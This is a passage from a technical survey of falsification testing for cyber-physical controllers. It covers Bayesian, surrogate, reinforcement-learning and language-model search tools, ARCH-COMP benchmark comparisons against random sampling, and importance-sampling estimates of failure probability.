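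A second formula, the *acquisition function*, uses the predictions to choose which candidate to run next. A popular one is *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the lowest value so far. Suppose that value is 16. Candidate A has a predicted value of 18 with a standard deviation of 2, and candidate B has 30 with a standard deviation of 15. A has the better predicted value, but its expected improvement is only 0.17, against 1.42 for B, so the algorithm runs B. Small improvements don't matter in falsification, which needs a value below zero. B has about a 2% chance of that and A practically none. Ramezani adapts the method to this goal with an acquisition function designed to find failing points instead of the global minimum.

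Ramezani puts the practical limit of standard Bayesian optimisation at about 15 dimensions. Beyond that, a realistic number of runs leaves most of the range uncertain, and the algorithm uses its runs to explore. Fitting one model to the whole range also gets harder, and the matrix K(X, X) grows with every run, which makes it slow to invert. The TuRBO variant fits its model only inside a box around the best input so far. It doubles the box after a series of improvements, halves it after a series of failures, and restarts when the box gets too small. In Ramezani's experiments, TuRBO helped on some problems that had been hard to falsify.

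The kernel above also handles jumps poorly because it assumes a very smooth function. A small change of throttle can trigger an extra gear shift and change the robustness value abruptly. The model then spreads the jump over nearby inputs and may smooth away a narrow strip of failing inputs. The Part-X algorithm divides the input range into boxes and fits a separate Gaussian process in each, and it needs the robustness value to be continuous only locally.

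The tester can also save runs by checking each one against several requirements. ConBO-LS, the Bayesian method in the competition, joins the ten transmission requirements with "and" into a single requirement. It starts with 100 samples, then searches for a run that violates any of the ten. When it finds one, it removes the violated requirement and continues with the rest. All ten share a budget of 1,500 runs.

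### Surrogate models of the system

A Gaussian process on robustness values reduces each run to one number. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) distinguishes tools that take this approach from those that learn a model of the system and predict its output signals. Each run gives such a model thousands of data points, and the search can use the model freely because simulating it takes little compute.

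Menghi, Nejati and colleagues (2019), in *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models*, introduced ARIsTEO, which works in a loop:

1. Run the real model a few times and fit a surrogate to its inputs and outputs.
2. Search for a counterexample on the surrogate, with as many cheap runs as needed.
3. Run the resulting input on the real model. If it violates the requirement, stop.
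4. Otherwise, refit the surrogate with the new run and return to step 2.

In the competition, ARIsTEO starts from a single run of the real model and uses a simple surrogate that predicts each output y from two earlier outputs and two earlier inputs u:

y(t) = a₁·y(t−1) + a₂·y(t−2) + b₁·u(t−2) + b₂·u(t−3)

Fitting the surrogate means finding good values for the coefficients a and b. Each false alarm uses one real run and improves the surrogate where it was wrong. Missed failures are worse, because the algorithm is unlikely to run an input that looks safe on the surrogate. For example, a linear formula with a short memory cannot reproduce a gear shift, so a violation that depends on the timing of shifts may never show up in step 2.

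Menghi and colleagues built ARIsTEO for slow models such as a satellite simulator from the company LuxSpace, which takes about 84 minutes to simulate one day. The simulator's inputs are four temperature signals with 16 control points each, and the satellite must point within 2 degrees of its target. ARIsTEO found violations of three requirements in about four hours each, while the established tool S-TaLiRo, which searches on the real model, found none in four hours. However, four hours allow fewer than three runs of the simulator, too few for almost any search on the real model to succeed.

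FReaK uses a more powerful surrogate based on the *Koopman operator*. This approach adds variables, computed from the original ones, until the system's behaviour becomes linear or nearly so. For example, a system whose next state is x₁′ = 0.9·x₁ and x₂′ = 0.5·x₂ + x₁² is nonlinear because of the square. Adding z = x₁² as a third variable gives z′ = 0.81·z and x₂′ = 0.5·x₂ + z, so all three equations are linear. Real systems seldom allow an exact conversion, so FReaK fits an approximate one to data.

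Linear models permit calculations that would be infeasible on the original model. As Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues summarise the method, FReaK computes all states that the linear model can reach, then uses mixed-integer linear programming to find its least robust run. This technique handles linear equations together with yes-or-no choices, such as which moment or which half of an "or" determines the robustness value. FReaK also needs steps 3 and 4 of ARIsTEO's loop, because the run it finds is optimal for the surrogate and the real model may behave differently. The method therefore depends on how well a linear model can approximate the system. Sudden jumps in behaviour are hard to approximate this way, and long signals with many logical choices make the optimisation problem large.

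A surrogate can also be a decision tree or a finite-state machine. DTFal fits a decision tree that divides the input range into boxes and predicts a robustness value for each, then samples from boxes whose predictions are negative or nearly negative. Because each prediction is an average over a box, DTFal can miss a failing region much smaller than the box. FalCAuN learns a finite-state machine and uses a model checker to search for a path that violates the requirement. To keep the machine small, it allows only throttle values of 0, 50 and 100 and brake values of 0 and 325 on the transmission, so it cannot find a violation that needs a throttle of 35.

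### Reinforcement learning

The methods so far choose a whole input signal before the run starts. In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent chooses the signal piece by piece during the run. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the loop. At each time step, the agent receives the system's current output and a reward, then selects the next input value, and the simulator advances one step. The agent carries what it has learned into the next run as a *policy*, a rule that maps the observed output to the next input. It can therefore learn to brake just after a gear shift without having to predict when the shift will come.

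Single steps are hard to reward when the requirement concerns the whole run. Corso and colleagues note that one can compute upper and lower bounds on the robustness of an unfinished run. For example, if a car on AT1 has reached 40 miles per hour after 5 seconds, its final robustness can be at most 80. But this upper bound changes only when the car exceeds its earlier top speed, and many steps therefore give no feedback. CRLFal, which entered the competition in 2026, rewards each step according to how much the system's behaviour at that moment contributes to a violation. It trains two neural networks. The *actor* proposes an input value, and the *critic* estimates the total future reward of that choice. The actor uses this estimate to improve.

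Neural networks normally need a lot of data, but CRLFal is limited to 100 runs in the competition. On the five-car problem, each run has 20 input segments, so the agent has about 2,000 choices to learn from if it makes one per segment. The actor alone has more than 40,000 weights. This approach can work if useful behaviour is simple, such as holding one pedal down. It is poorly suited to rare violations that need a long and exact sequence of inputs, because the rewards can't guide the agent towards such a sequence until it has come near one by chance.

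Step-by-step control also requires a simulator that can pause and accept new inputs, which not every industrial model allows. Methods borrowed from robot motion planning have the same requirement. For example, the method in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* builds a tree of partial simulations and extends its branches. Adaptive stress testing, a method for finding likely failures of aircraft systems, also commonly relies on reinforcement learning.

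### Language models

All these algorithms treat the inputs as numbers and ignore what they represent. A person who knows what a throttle does would press the accelerator on the first attempt at AT1. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built LLM-Falsifier to use that kind of knowledge by replacing the optimiser with a large language model.

A script first reads the names and ranges of the inputs from the Simulink files and the names of the relevant outputs from the formula. It combines them into a prompt with these parts:

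- the task, which is to find inputs with a negative robustness value
- the STL formula and the output it concerns, such as speed
- each of the ten numbers with its range and meaning, for example "Throttle level at t=0.0s"
- the ten most recent runs, each with its input, its robustness value and the outputs at the control-point times
- for each of these runs, the critical time and the signal values at that time
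- a request for a new input, different from the earlier ones, that is likely to score lower

The language model replies with ten numbers, the simulator runs them, and the script adds the result to the history. The first prompt has an empty history, so even the first run comes from the model. The script keeps only the last ten runs in the history, whether they were good or bad. An earlier technique for optimising with language models instead asks for several candidates at a time and keeps only the best in the prompt.

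Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues removed parts of the prompt to see which ones help. With only numbered inputs and scores, the small model GPT-5 nano took 25.2 runs on average to violate AT1 and failed in one of ten trials. When the prompt included the formula and the signal names, it took 1.4 runs and always succeeded. An open model, gpt-oss-20b, violated AT1 on its first attempt, and its reasoning included the line "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed." The search in this case relies mostly on knowledge about cars. The benchmark has also been public for more than a decade, so it may be in the models' training data.

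The advantage shrinks when the names give little hint of how to cause a violation. One requirement concerns a controller that positions a levitating magnet and whose only input is a reference position. Within 100 runs, GPT-5 mini violated it in one of ten trials and the other two models in none, although all three violated another requirement on the same controller at the first attempt in every trial. Plateaus also remain a problem, as the gear rules showed earlier, because the names do not indicate when the gearbox shifts. Larger models with more reasoning generally did better, so these results from small 2025 models may understate what current ones can do. The larger models with more reasoning also took longer. GPT-5 mini needed about 82 seconds per proposal on the transmission, which is worthwhile if a simulation takes an hour but not if it takes a second.

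GLLMPro, another newcomer to the 2026 competition, asks GPT-5 for up to eight candidates at once. A filter removes candidates that are malformed, out of range or identical to an earlier test, and these do not count as simulations. For each candidate, GPT-5 also outputs the earlier test it builds on and a reason. After a search, the developers can arrange the candidates into family trees and see whether the search explored new regions or refined old ones. The reasons are only a rough guide to how the model produced the candidates.

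### What "converges with probability one" means

Some search algorithms have been proved to *converge with probability one*. For a falsifier, this usually means that if counterexamples exist, the chance of finding one approaches 100% as the number of runs grows without limit. Uniform random sampling has this property whenever the failing volume v is above zero, because the chance of missing it in all n runs, (1 − v)^n, then shrinks towards zero. In the example with ten 30% ranges, the guarantee holds, but the chance of finding a counterexample within 1,500 runs is only 0.9%.

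Abbas and colleagues prove a related theorem for their random walk. They assume that the set of inputs is finite, which is true on any computer because it stores numbers with limited precision, and that proposals can eventually lead from any input to any other. With β fixed, the share of time the walk spends at input x then approaches a value proportional to exp(−β·ρ(x)), so in the long run the walk visits inputs with low robustness more often.

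The theorem describes the walk's long-run behavior, but falsification stops at the first failure, and the theorem gives little information about how long that takes to find. As an extreme case, suppose the failing volume is again 6 in a million, every failing input scores just below zero, every passing input scores exactly 50, and the walk draws its proposals evenly from the whole range. With β = 0.5, a walk that continued forever would spend more than 99.999% of its time on failing inputs. But before the first failure, all scores are equal and nothing guides the walk, so finding that failure takes about 170,000 runs on average, exactly as with random sampling.

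Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the walk takes an "invariably large" number of steps to settle into its long-run pattern, and that this number grows with the number of possible inputs. If an input consists of ten numbers, each with 1,000 possible values, there are 10^30 possible inputs.

The guarantee is also easy to obtain. Any search algorithm, however bad, will converge with probability one if every hundredth run is replaced with a uniform random one and v is above zero. The average wait is then at most about 100/v runs. The proof relies only on the random runs, so it cannot show that the other 99 in each hundred are useful. A tester with 1,500 runs needs to know how the chance of finding a failure grows over those runs on similar problems, which requires experiments or further assumptions about the landscape.

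## Whether guided search beats random sampling

Guided search beats uniform random sampling when very few inputs violate the requirement. When violations are common, random sampling often needs no more runs than the guided tools, and sometimes fewer. Most of the evidence comes from the ARCH-COMP competition, whose results also depend heavily on the form of the input signals and on how much each team tuned its tool.

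### How the competition compares tools

Each tool gets ten trials per requirement, because most of the algorithms make random choices, and each trial may use up to 1,500 simulations. The organisers include uniform random sampling as a baseline. For each tool, they count the trials that found a violation and average the number of simulations those trials took. They do not rank tools by running time, since every team uses its own computers.

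The validator then checks the submitted inputs, including whether each reported robustness value agrees with the verdict. It does not yet support every model, and it has had to allow for rounding errors. When Ernst and colleagues introduced the check in 2021, they accepted slightly positive robustness values if the tool had reported a violation. For AT1, the 120-mile-per-hour limit, they allowed 1.2 miles per hour. The earlier near miss, with a margin of +0.42, would have counted as a violation under that rule if a tool had reported it as one.

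*ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same random-sampling figures as the 2026 report, and the 2026 results for the Bayesian tool ConBO-LS also come from 2025. FReaK, the strongest tool of 2025, did not take part in 2026.

### Large gains on some requirements, losses on others

The table shows some of the results Khandait and colleagues report for 2026, all with the prescribed input format, in which signals stay constant between evenly spaced jumps. Each number is the average number of runs a tool took to find a violation. Where a tool succeeded in only some of its ten trials, the number of successes is in brackets. A dash means there is no result.

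| Requirement | Random | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | ConBO-LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | none | 30.7 | 472.6 (8) | 1.0 | 1,131.7 (5) |
| AT51 | 20.5 | 40.7 | 34.0 | 36.4 | 10.1 |
| AT6a | 156.6 | 33.8 | 108.2 | 30.7 | 304.5 |
| AFC27 | none | – | 2.5 | 1.3 | 101.8 |
| CC2 | 12.4 | 4.2 | none | 1.1 | 14.8 |
| CC4 | none | 43.6 (8) | 522.8 (8) | – | 1,387.3 (1) |
| CC5 | 37.4 | 4.5 | 52.2 | 250.9 (7) | 32.2 |

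Guided search most clearly beat random sampling on AT1. Random sampling found no violation in ten trials, while CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning, needed about 31 runs to find one, and GLLMPro, which gets inputs from GPT-5, found one on the first run every time. Two other guided tools, ARIsTEO and ATheNA, also failed in all ten trials, although ATheNA had the handwritten hint described earlier. ConBO-LS was at a disadvantage because it had to split one budget of 1,500 runs among all ten transmission requirements.

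AFC27 gives more direct evidence that feedback from earlier runs helps. It requires a fuel controller to keep an error measure below 0.008 from one to five seconds after an abrupt throttle change. ConBO-LS tests 100 sampled inputs before it uses its predictions, and it took 101.8 runs on average to find a violation. So apparently the initial samples contained no violation, and the first or second guided run found one.

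On the model of five cars in a line, ForeSee did much better than random sampling on one requirement and much worse on another, though both concern the gap between the last two cars. On CC4, ForeSee succeeded in eight trials and random sampling in none. On CC2, ForeSee failed in all ten trials, while random sampling succeeded every time after about 12 runs. ForeSee had also done poorly on CC2 in 2025, when it succeeded in two trials.

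Random sampling did well where failing inputs were common. With the prescribed format, it found a violation in all ten trials for each of 15 requirements. With free-form inputs, where each team chooses the shape of its signals, it took an average of 7.6 runs to violate AT2, a limit on engine speed, while the guided tools in that year's table averaged between 9.7 and 179.2. On CC5, which links the gap between one pair of cars to the later gap between another, random sampling averaged 28.5 runs with free-form inputs, and the best guided tool of 2025 averaged 31.4.

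Small differences like these mean little. If every run has the same chance of success, the standard deviation of the number of runs needed is about equal to its mean, so an average over ten trials has a standard error of roughly a third of that mean. An average of 7.6 could easily have come out as 10. But this noise is too small to explain ATheNA's average of 179.2 runs on AT2.

FReaK's 2025 results are the strongest evidence for guided search. With free-form inputs, it reported violations of each of 21 requirements in all ten trials. It needed an average of 4.8 runs to find a violation of AT1 and 177 for CC4, while random sampling never found a violation of either.

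The organisers named no winner in either year, explaining that the tools work in very different ways, that none has a definite advantage over all the others, and that many teams entered only some of the problems. Some tools also need time-consuming tuning for each experiment. The organisers advise engineers to choose the tool that fits their needs.

### The input format can reverse a result

Random sampling violated AT51 in 1 of 10 trials with free-form inputs and in all 10 with the prescribed format. The free-form table is therefore misleading, because not every tool in it used free-form inputs. CRLFal and FlexiFal support only the prescribed format, and the organisers copied their results into the free-form table. ForeSee's figures for AT51 are also identical in the two tables. The free-form table thus shows these three guided tools succeeding in all 10 trials and random sampling in only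 one. When all four used the prescribed format, random sampling needed 20.5 runs, fewer than the guided tools, which needed between 34 and 78.

The input format affects other tools too. In 2021, Breach found a violation of AT1 in all 50 trials with free-form inputs, after 11 runs on average, but in none of the 50 trials with the prescribed format. Its search begins with up to 64 corner inputs. More control points mean more corners, so Breach probably ran out of attempts before it reached a corner with enough full throttle.

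The steam condenser is an even stronger example. FReaK was the only tool to violate the condenser's requirement in 2025. Using free-form inputs, it succeeded in all ten trials, after 45.1 runs on average. No tool succeeded in 2026. But Ernst and colleagues list three tools that succeeded in 2021, also with free-form inputs. Breach succeeded in 48 of 50 trials by generating pulses. S-TaLiRo combined simulated annealing with a local search based on optimal control and succeeded in all 50. zlscheck also succeeded in all 50, after only 2.1 runs on average. Its developers had rewritten the model in a language that let the tool calculate how a small change in each input would affect the robustness value.

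In 2021, no tool found an input in the prescribed format that violated the condenser's requirement. This suggests that the format accounts for much of the difficulty, although several tools have also failed with free-form inputs. The organisers did not run random sampling on the condenser with free-form inputs in 2025, so FReaK's success there does not show that it outperforms random sampling.

Free choice also lets teams use knowledge of the answer in the setup, which can shrink the search considerably before the first run. Under the rules, input shapes should be "reasonable" and not rely on knowledge of the solution, and the participants agreed to judge this by common sense. In 2021, the FalStar team limited its signals to at most four control points, already knowing that this was enough to violate every transmission requirement. The zlscheck team varied the spacing by requirement on the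 same car, such as 5 seconds for AT6a and 15 for AT6c.

### Language models as search tools

In September 2026, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared LLM-Falsifier with the 2025 competition results. They used GPT-5 mini with free-form inputs on 21 requirements, and ranked tools by successful trials and then by average number of runs. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 of the 21, including two ties. On CCx, a combined requirement on the five cars, it needed 9.0 runs on average, compared with 110.5 for FReaK. On six requirements, it succeeded on the first run of every trial.

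It failed on AT51, AT54 (the matching rule for fourth gear), the steam condenser and one version of the magnet controller's requirement. On the standard version of that requirement, it succeeded in one trial, on run 97. To save money, the researchers stopped each trial after 100 runs instead of 1,500, so a longer search might have done better. In 2026, GLLMPro, with a newer setup and up to 1,500 runs, found violations of both AT51 and AT54 in all ten trials. But it used a larger model and the prescribed format, which also makes violations of both requirements easy to find by random sampling.

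The comparison with random sampling also has a flaw. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list zero successes for random sampling on four requirements, but according to the 2025 report, the organisers never ran it on those requirements with free-form inputs. One of the four is NNx, a requirement on the magnet controller that LLM-Falsifier violated on its first run every time. With the prescribed input format, random sampling violated NNx in 8 of 10 trials, though it took 457 runs on average.

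In the researchers' own results, FReaK found a violation of the F-16 requirement on its first run in all ten trials. Breach did the same on CC2 in all 50 trials in 2021. The researchers consider first-run success nearly impossible for a purely numerical method, which has no information at that point, but a numerical tool can succeed if its first input happens to be a good one, such as a corner. First-run successes provide little evidence about whether guidance helps, because there is no earlier run to guide the search.

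In the experiments with reduced prompts, adding the signal names and the formula cut GPT-5 nano's average on AT1 from 25.2 runs to 1.4. On CC3, another five-car requirement, the average fell from 14.7 to 1.0. But on NNx, the model found a violation on the first run in every trial even with only numbered inputs and scores, so its default guess was evidently already a counterexample.

On CC5, adding the original signal names and the formula made the search worse. The model succeeded in all ten trials without them, after 12 runs on average, but in only five with them, after an average of 59. GLLMPro, which also uses the original names, failed in three trials on CC5 and needed 251 runs on average in the others, against 37 for random sampling. The names may lead the model to a plausible plan that does not work, which it then keeps refining.

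The models may also have seen these problems in training. *RTL-BenchMT* (2026), a paper on benchmarks for generating hardware code, warns that language-model methods tend to overfit public problems by memorising examples or exploiting superficial patterns in the descriptions. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues do not address this possibility. The limitations they state are the cost and delay of the models, the reliance on meaningful names and the limited evidence about how the main model reasons.

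The tests with and without names cannot show whether the language model had memorised the benchmark, because a model that had would also need the names to recognise it. LLM-Falsifier's failures on AT51 are evidence against simple memorisation of answers, since it found no violation even though the competition reports have published ATheNA's hint for that requirement, including the three throttle values to aim for. A better test would use new benchmark models and requirements, or rename the signals and change the limits in the existing ones.

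### What the averages leave out

The competition's averages include only successful trials, which can make an unreliable tool look fast. In 2025, ARIsTEO took an average of 24.4 runs to violate AT6a with free-form inputs, and random sampling took 74.4. But ARIsTEO succeeded in only five of its ten trials. If each failed trial used all 1,500 runs, ARIsTEO made 7,622 runs to find five violations, or about 1,524 per violation. Random sampling succeeded in every trial, so it needed an average of 74.4 runs per violation.

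A lower cap on runs also reduces the average among successful trials. Suppose each run of a search has a 1 in 200 chance of success. The search would need 200 runs on average without a cap. With a cap of 100, it would succeed in about 39% of trials, and the successful trials would take only 46 runs on average. LLM-Falsifier's average of 58.6 runs on CC4, from five successful trials, therefore understates how many runs it needed to find a violation. CRLFal also had a cap of 100 runs, but this matters less on AT1, where it never failed.

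Some entries do not follow the stated rules. On CC4 with the prescribed format, ConBO-LS has one success, a mean of 1,387.3 runs and a median of 1,500. With a single success, the mean and median should be equal. The figures fit if the nine failed trials counted as 1,500 runs each and the successful one took 373. On CCx with the prescribed format, FReaK averaged 1,723.6 runs in 2025, which is above the limit for a single trial.

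Results can also change from year to year. With free-form inputs, ARIsTEO found violations of AT6c in all ten trials in 2025 and in none in 2026, although the two reports describe the same configuration. Chance can't plausibly explain this change, so something in the setup probably differed. Ranking tools on one year's results is therefore risky.

### Human work and weak baselines

The run counts also leave out work that people did beforehand. ATheNA needs a handwritten hint for every requirement. The FlexiFal team chose the size of its initial dataset by trial and error, looking for the smallest that still led to a violation, and the published averages presumably exclude those trial runs. An engineer with a new controller would have to repeat this work, and could not check whether the tuning had succeeded without already knowing a counterexample.

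Hand-tuning a tool makes its comparison with random sampling harder to interpret, since random sampling is not tuned. If the tool wins, the reason may be the engineer's tuning and not the search algorithm. Tuning does not guarantee a good result, however, as ATheNA's failures on AT1 show.

Uniform random sampling is also a weak baseline when violations occur at extreme inputs. Ernst and colleagues remark that when Breach consistently succeeds within 100 runs, the problem can probably be solved by extreme inputs or a quick random exploration. This was the case for many of the 2021 problems. With the prescribed format, Breach needed at most 7 runs on average on four of the gear-shifting rules and on CC1 and CC2. A guided tool can therefore beat random sampling just by trying the corners of the input space early. To show that the guidance itself helps, the tool would have to beat the mixture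 of corners and random points that Ramezani recommends as a baseline.

In 2025, ForeSee found a violation of AFC33, another requirement on the fuel controller, on the first run of all ten trials, while random sampling, ARIsTEO and ATheNA never found one. ForeSee had no earlier results to guide its first run, so its advantage must have come from its starting input or another part of its setup.

### Problems that researchers know can fail

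The competition's organisers mostly select requirements with known violations. Ernst and colleagues say they set the limits for the fuel controller to make a violation possible but reasonably hard to find. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* similarly turned 11 requirements into 60 by changing a constant in each to make violations easier or harder to find.

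This is sensible for comparing search tools, because a problem without a counterexample gives every tool the same score. But it leaves out the situation that matters most before a product's release, when engineers have already fixed the obvious faults and any remaining failures may be extremely rare. On the 15 requirements that random sampling always violated with the prescribed format, it needed an average of 1.5 to 472 runs to find a violation, so failing inputs made up roughly 0.2% to two thirds of the space it sampled.

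Suppose a nearly safe controller fails on only one input in a million. Random sampling would have a 0.15% chance of finding a failure in 1,500 runs. To have an even chance in those runs, a guided search would need to raise the odds on each run several hundredfold on average. The largest of the 15 averages is 472 runs, for AT6b, a relative of AT6a, and the best guided tool there reduced it to 53, a factor of about nine. Guided search can gain much more, as it did on AT1, but there the speed rises steadily as the driver presses the accelerator. If the robustness value gives no similar guidance towards a failure, the same tool may do no better than random sampling, and the tester usually does not know in advance whether it will.

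The benchmark also cannot show how often a failed search means the model is safe. If nearly every requirement has a violation, nearly every unsuccessful trial has missed one. Engineers testing a real controller face a different mix of safe and unsafe designs, which the competition does not estimate.

In 2025 the organisers added five synthetic models, generated automatically to make up for the shortage of benchmarks. In both 2025 and 2026, every tool that tried one of these models, SB2, failed to find a counterexample. The search results alone do not show whether counterexamples are very rare or don't exist.

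## Estimating how likely failure is

A counterexample shows that a controller can fail, but not how often it will. Search tools choose inputs that bring the controller close to failure, whether or not those inputs occur in use. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) object in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that falsification often returns exotic scenarios that do not help engineers decide what to fix first. To measure risk, the tester has to estimate the failure probability P, the chance of a violation when inputs follow the operating distribution p(x).

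### Failing volume is not risk

Suppose a drone's landing controller has one input, gust speed, which ranges from 0 to 40 metres per second. The controller fails in every gust above 30 and, because of a resonance, in gusts between 2.00 and 2.04. In use, gusts average 2 metres per second, and the chance that a gust exceeds g is e^(−g/2).

| Fault | Share of the input range | Chance per landing |
|---|---|---|
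| Gusts above 30 | 25% | 0.00003% |
| Gusts from 2.00 to 2.04 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

The first fault has 250 times the failing volume of the second but is about 24,000 times less likely to cause a failure. Uniform random sampling finds the first after 4 runs on average and the second after 1,000. An engineer who stopped testing after fixing the first would leave almost all of the risk in place.

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap in a real detector, a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's front camera. Their algorithm chose 999 simulated views, and the network missed the runway in 571 of them (57%), but they estimated the chance of a miss under the operating distribution at only 0.58%.

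A fixed list of test scenarios has the same limitation. *TeraSim (2025)*, which presents a traffic simulator, points out that crashes per mile in such tests do not estimate the real crash rate, because predefined scenarios do not occur in the same proportions as on real roads.

### Counting failures in random runs

The simplest estimate comes from *Monte Carlo sampling*. The tester draws n inputs from p, runs them all and takes the share that fail:

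P̂ = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1{f(xᵢ) violates the requirement}

Each term is 1 with probability P and 0 otherwise, so its mean is P and its variance is P(1 − P). The average of n independent terms has variance P(1 − P)/n. Taking the square root and dividing by P gives the relative error:

√(P(1 − P)/n) / P = √((1 − P)/(nP)) ≈ 1/√(nP)

If each run fails with probability P, the expected number of failures in n runs is nP. Estimating P with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, and so about 100/P runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation (2026)* gives the same rule. At one second per run, P = 10⁻⁶ requires 10⁸ runs, or about three years, and P = 10⁻⁹ requires 10¹¹ runs, or more than 3,000 years. Probabilities this small arise in practice. *Simulating the Unseen (2025)* puts the chance of a crash at any one moment in road traffic between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶.

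As with uniform random sampling, many runs are needed because failures are rare, not because of long input signals or plateaus. For *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024), Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues collected 1,000 failures of a simulated lunar lander as reference data. The lander missed its pad in about 1 of 1.8 million runs, so this took 2 billion runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core.

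### Sampling where failures are common

*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution q, called the *proposal*, under which failures are more common, and then corrects for the change. The correction follows from multiplying and dividing by q(x) inside the integral that defines P:

P = ∫ 1{f(x) violates} · p(x) dx = ∫ 1{f(x) violates} · [p(x)/q(x)] · q(x) dx

The second integral is an average over q. The tester can therefore draw x₁, …, xₙ from q and compute

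P̂ = (1/n) · Σᵢ w(xᵢ) · 1{f(xᵢ) violates}, with w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

The weight w reduces the contribution of any failure that q produces more often than real use does. If q can produce every failing input that can occur under p, the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals P.

Take a system with one input that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose it fails whenever the input exceeds 5. The exact failure probability is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, so Monte Carlo sampling needs about 350 million runs for a 10% error. Now let q be a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. Half of its samples fail, and the weights are

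w(x) = e^(−x²/2) / e^(−(x−5)²/2) = e^(12.5 − 5x)

A failure at x = 5 has weight 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, and one at x = 6 has weight 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, because the operating distribution produces a 6 far less often than a 5. With n runs, the relative error is 2.4/√n, so about 570 runs reduce it to 10%. Monte Carlo sampling would need about 600,000 times as many runs to reach the same error.

The ideal q would produce only failures, in proportion to their likelihood under p. Every weight would then equal P, and a single run would give the exact answer. But constructing this q requires knowing P and all the failing inputs, so practical methods approximate it from earlier runs.

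### A failing region the sampler misses

Suppose the same system also fails below −4.5. This region has a probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, which raises the total probability of failure to 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. A tester who knows only about the first region and keeps the proposal centred on 5 would find the second only by drawing a value at least 9.5 standard deviations below the proposal's mean, which happens about once in 10²¹ samples.

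With 10,000 runs, the tester would report a failure probability of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ with an apparent error of 2.4%. The true value is 13 times higher. The usual error estimate comes from the spread of the weighted results, and a region without samples adds nothing to that spread.

The estimator is still unbiased, because q gives every number some chance of being drawn. A failure at −4.5 would have a weight of e³⁵, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁵, and a single one among 10,000 runs would raise the estimated probability to more than 100 billion. These impossible values are just rare enough to make the long-run average correct. With any realistic number of runs, an unbiased estimate can still be badly wrong.

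A proposal that draws half its samples around 5 and half around −4.5 solves the problem, with an error of about 3% after 10,000 runs. But the tester has to know that the second region exists. A common precaution is to draw some samples from p itself. If these make up a tenth of the total, no weight can exceed 10, so one unexpected failure can no longer produce an absurd estimate. Finding the second region would still take about 3 million runs on average.

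*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) proposes an importance-sampling estimator with error bounds that hold for a finite number of runs. Any such bound requires some restriction on the weights, and the tester must be able to justify that restriction for inputs that no run has tried.

### Learning the proposal

The cross-entropy method, described earlier as a search algorithm, can also learn a proposal. For this purpose, it starts from the operating distribution and weights each elite by p(x)/q(x), so that the new centre is

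μ = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weights shift the proposal towards the most likely failures instead of the most extreme ones. In the one-region example, suppose the method keeps the 10% of each batch closest to failing and leaves the standard deviation at 1. With large batches, the proposal's centre moves from 0 to 1.8, 3.3, 4.8 and then 5.2. The method then estimates the failure probability using samples from the final distribution.

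A single bell curve cannot fit two separate regions well. It can cover one and miss the other, or become wide enough to cover both and waste most samples between them. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) observed the first problem in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, using a simulated pendulum that a controller must keep upright. Random torques can make the pendulum fall left or right, but the cross-entropy method converged on torques that pushed it in only one direction. The method's estimates averaged 54% too low, with a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points over ten trials, so repeating the procedure would not have revealed the error.

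When runs are long, small mismatches between p and q can also leave a few runs with nearly all the weight. If a run has a random disturbance at each of T time steps, its weight is the product of T ratios. A ratio of 1.05 at each of 200 steps gives a weight of about 17,000.

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer propose SPAIS, a method that chooses disturbances according to the simulation's current state. A small neural network receives this state and outputs a normal distribution for the next disturbance. On the pendulum, the network learned to push left when the pendulum leaned left and right when it leaned right, so one network could produce falls in both directions.

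To train the network, SPAIS keeps a set of runs and repeatedly proposes replacements generated by the network. It accepts a replacement with probability min(1, w′/w), where w′ and w are the weights of the new and old runs. It then adjusts the network to make the retained runs more likely. During training, a smooth curve replaces the strict pass or fail verdict, so that runs that nearly fail also get some weight. Without it, almost every weight would be zero at the start. The final estimate uses the strict verdicts.

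Each method had 50,000 runs per trial. PG-AIS, one of the baselines, is an earlier method that uses reinforcement learning to learn its proposal. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the reference failure probability. In the crosswalk problem, a car must avoid a pedestrian, and the F-16 problem is again about avoiding the ground.

| Method | Pendulum | Crosswalk | F-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
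| Monte Carlo | 81% | 28% | 74% |
| Cross-entropy | 53% | 22% | 113% |
| PG-AIS | 47% | 41% | 94% |
| SPAIS | 6% | 9% | 9% |

SPAIS also had the smallest error on a fourth problem, aircraft collision avoidance. All four failure probabilities were between 2 and 7 in 100,000. Monte Carlo sampling would find, on average, only about one pendulum failure in 50,000 runs, so its large error is expected. The reference values came from 10 million Monte Carlo runs, which included about 200 pendulum failures. The pendulum reference value is therefore uncertain by about 7%, as much as the error reported for SPAIS on that problem.

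SPAIS needs access to the simulation's state at every step. The experiments also don't show how well it would work at a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, where even a reference value would be hard to obtain.

### Multilevel splitting

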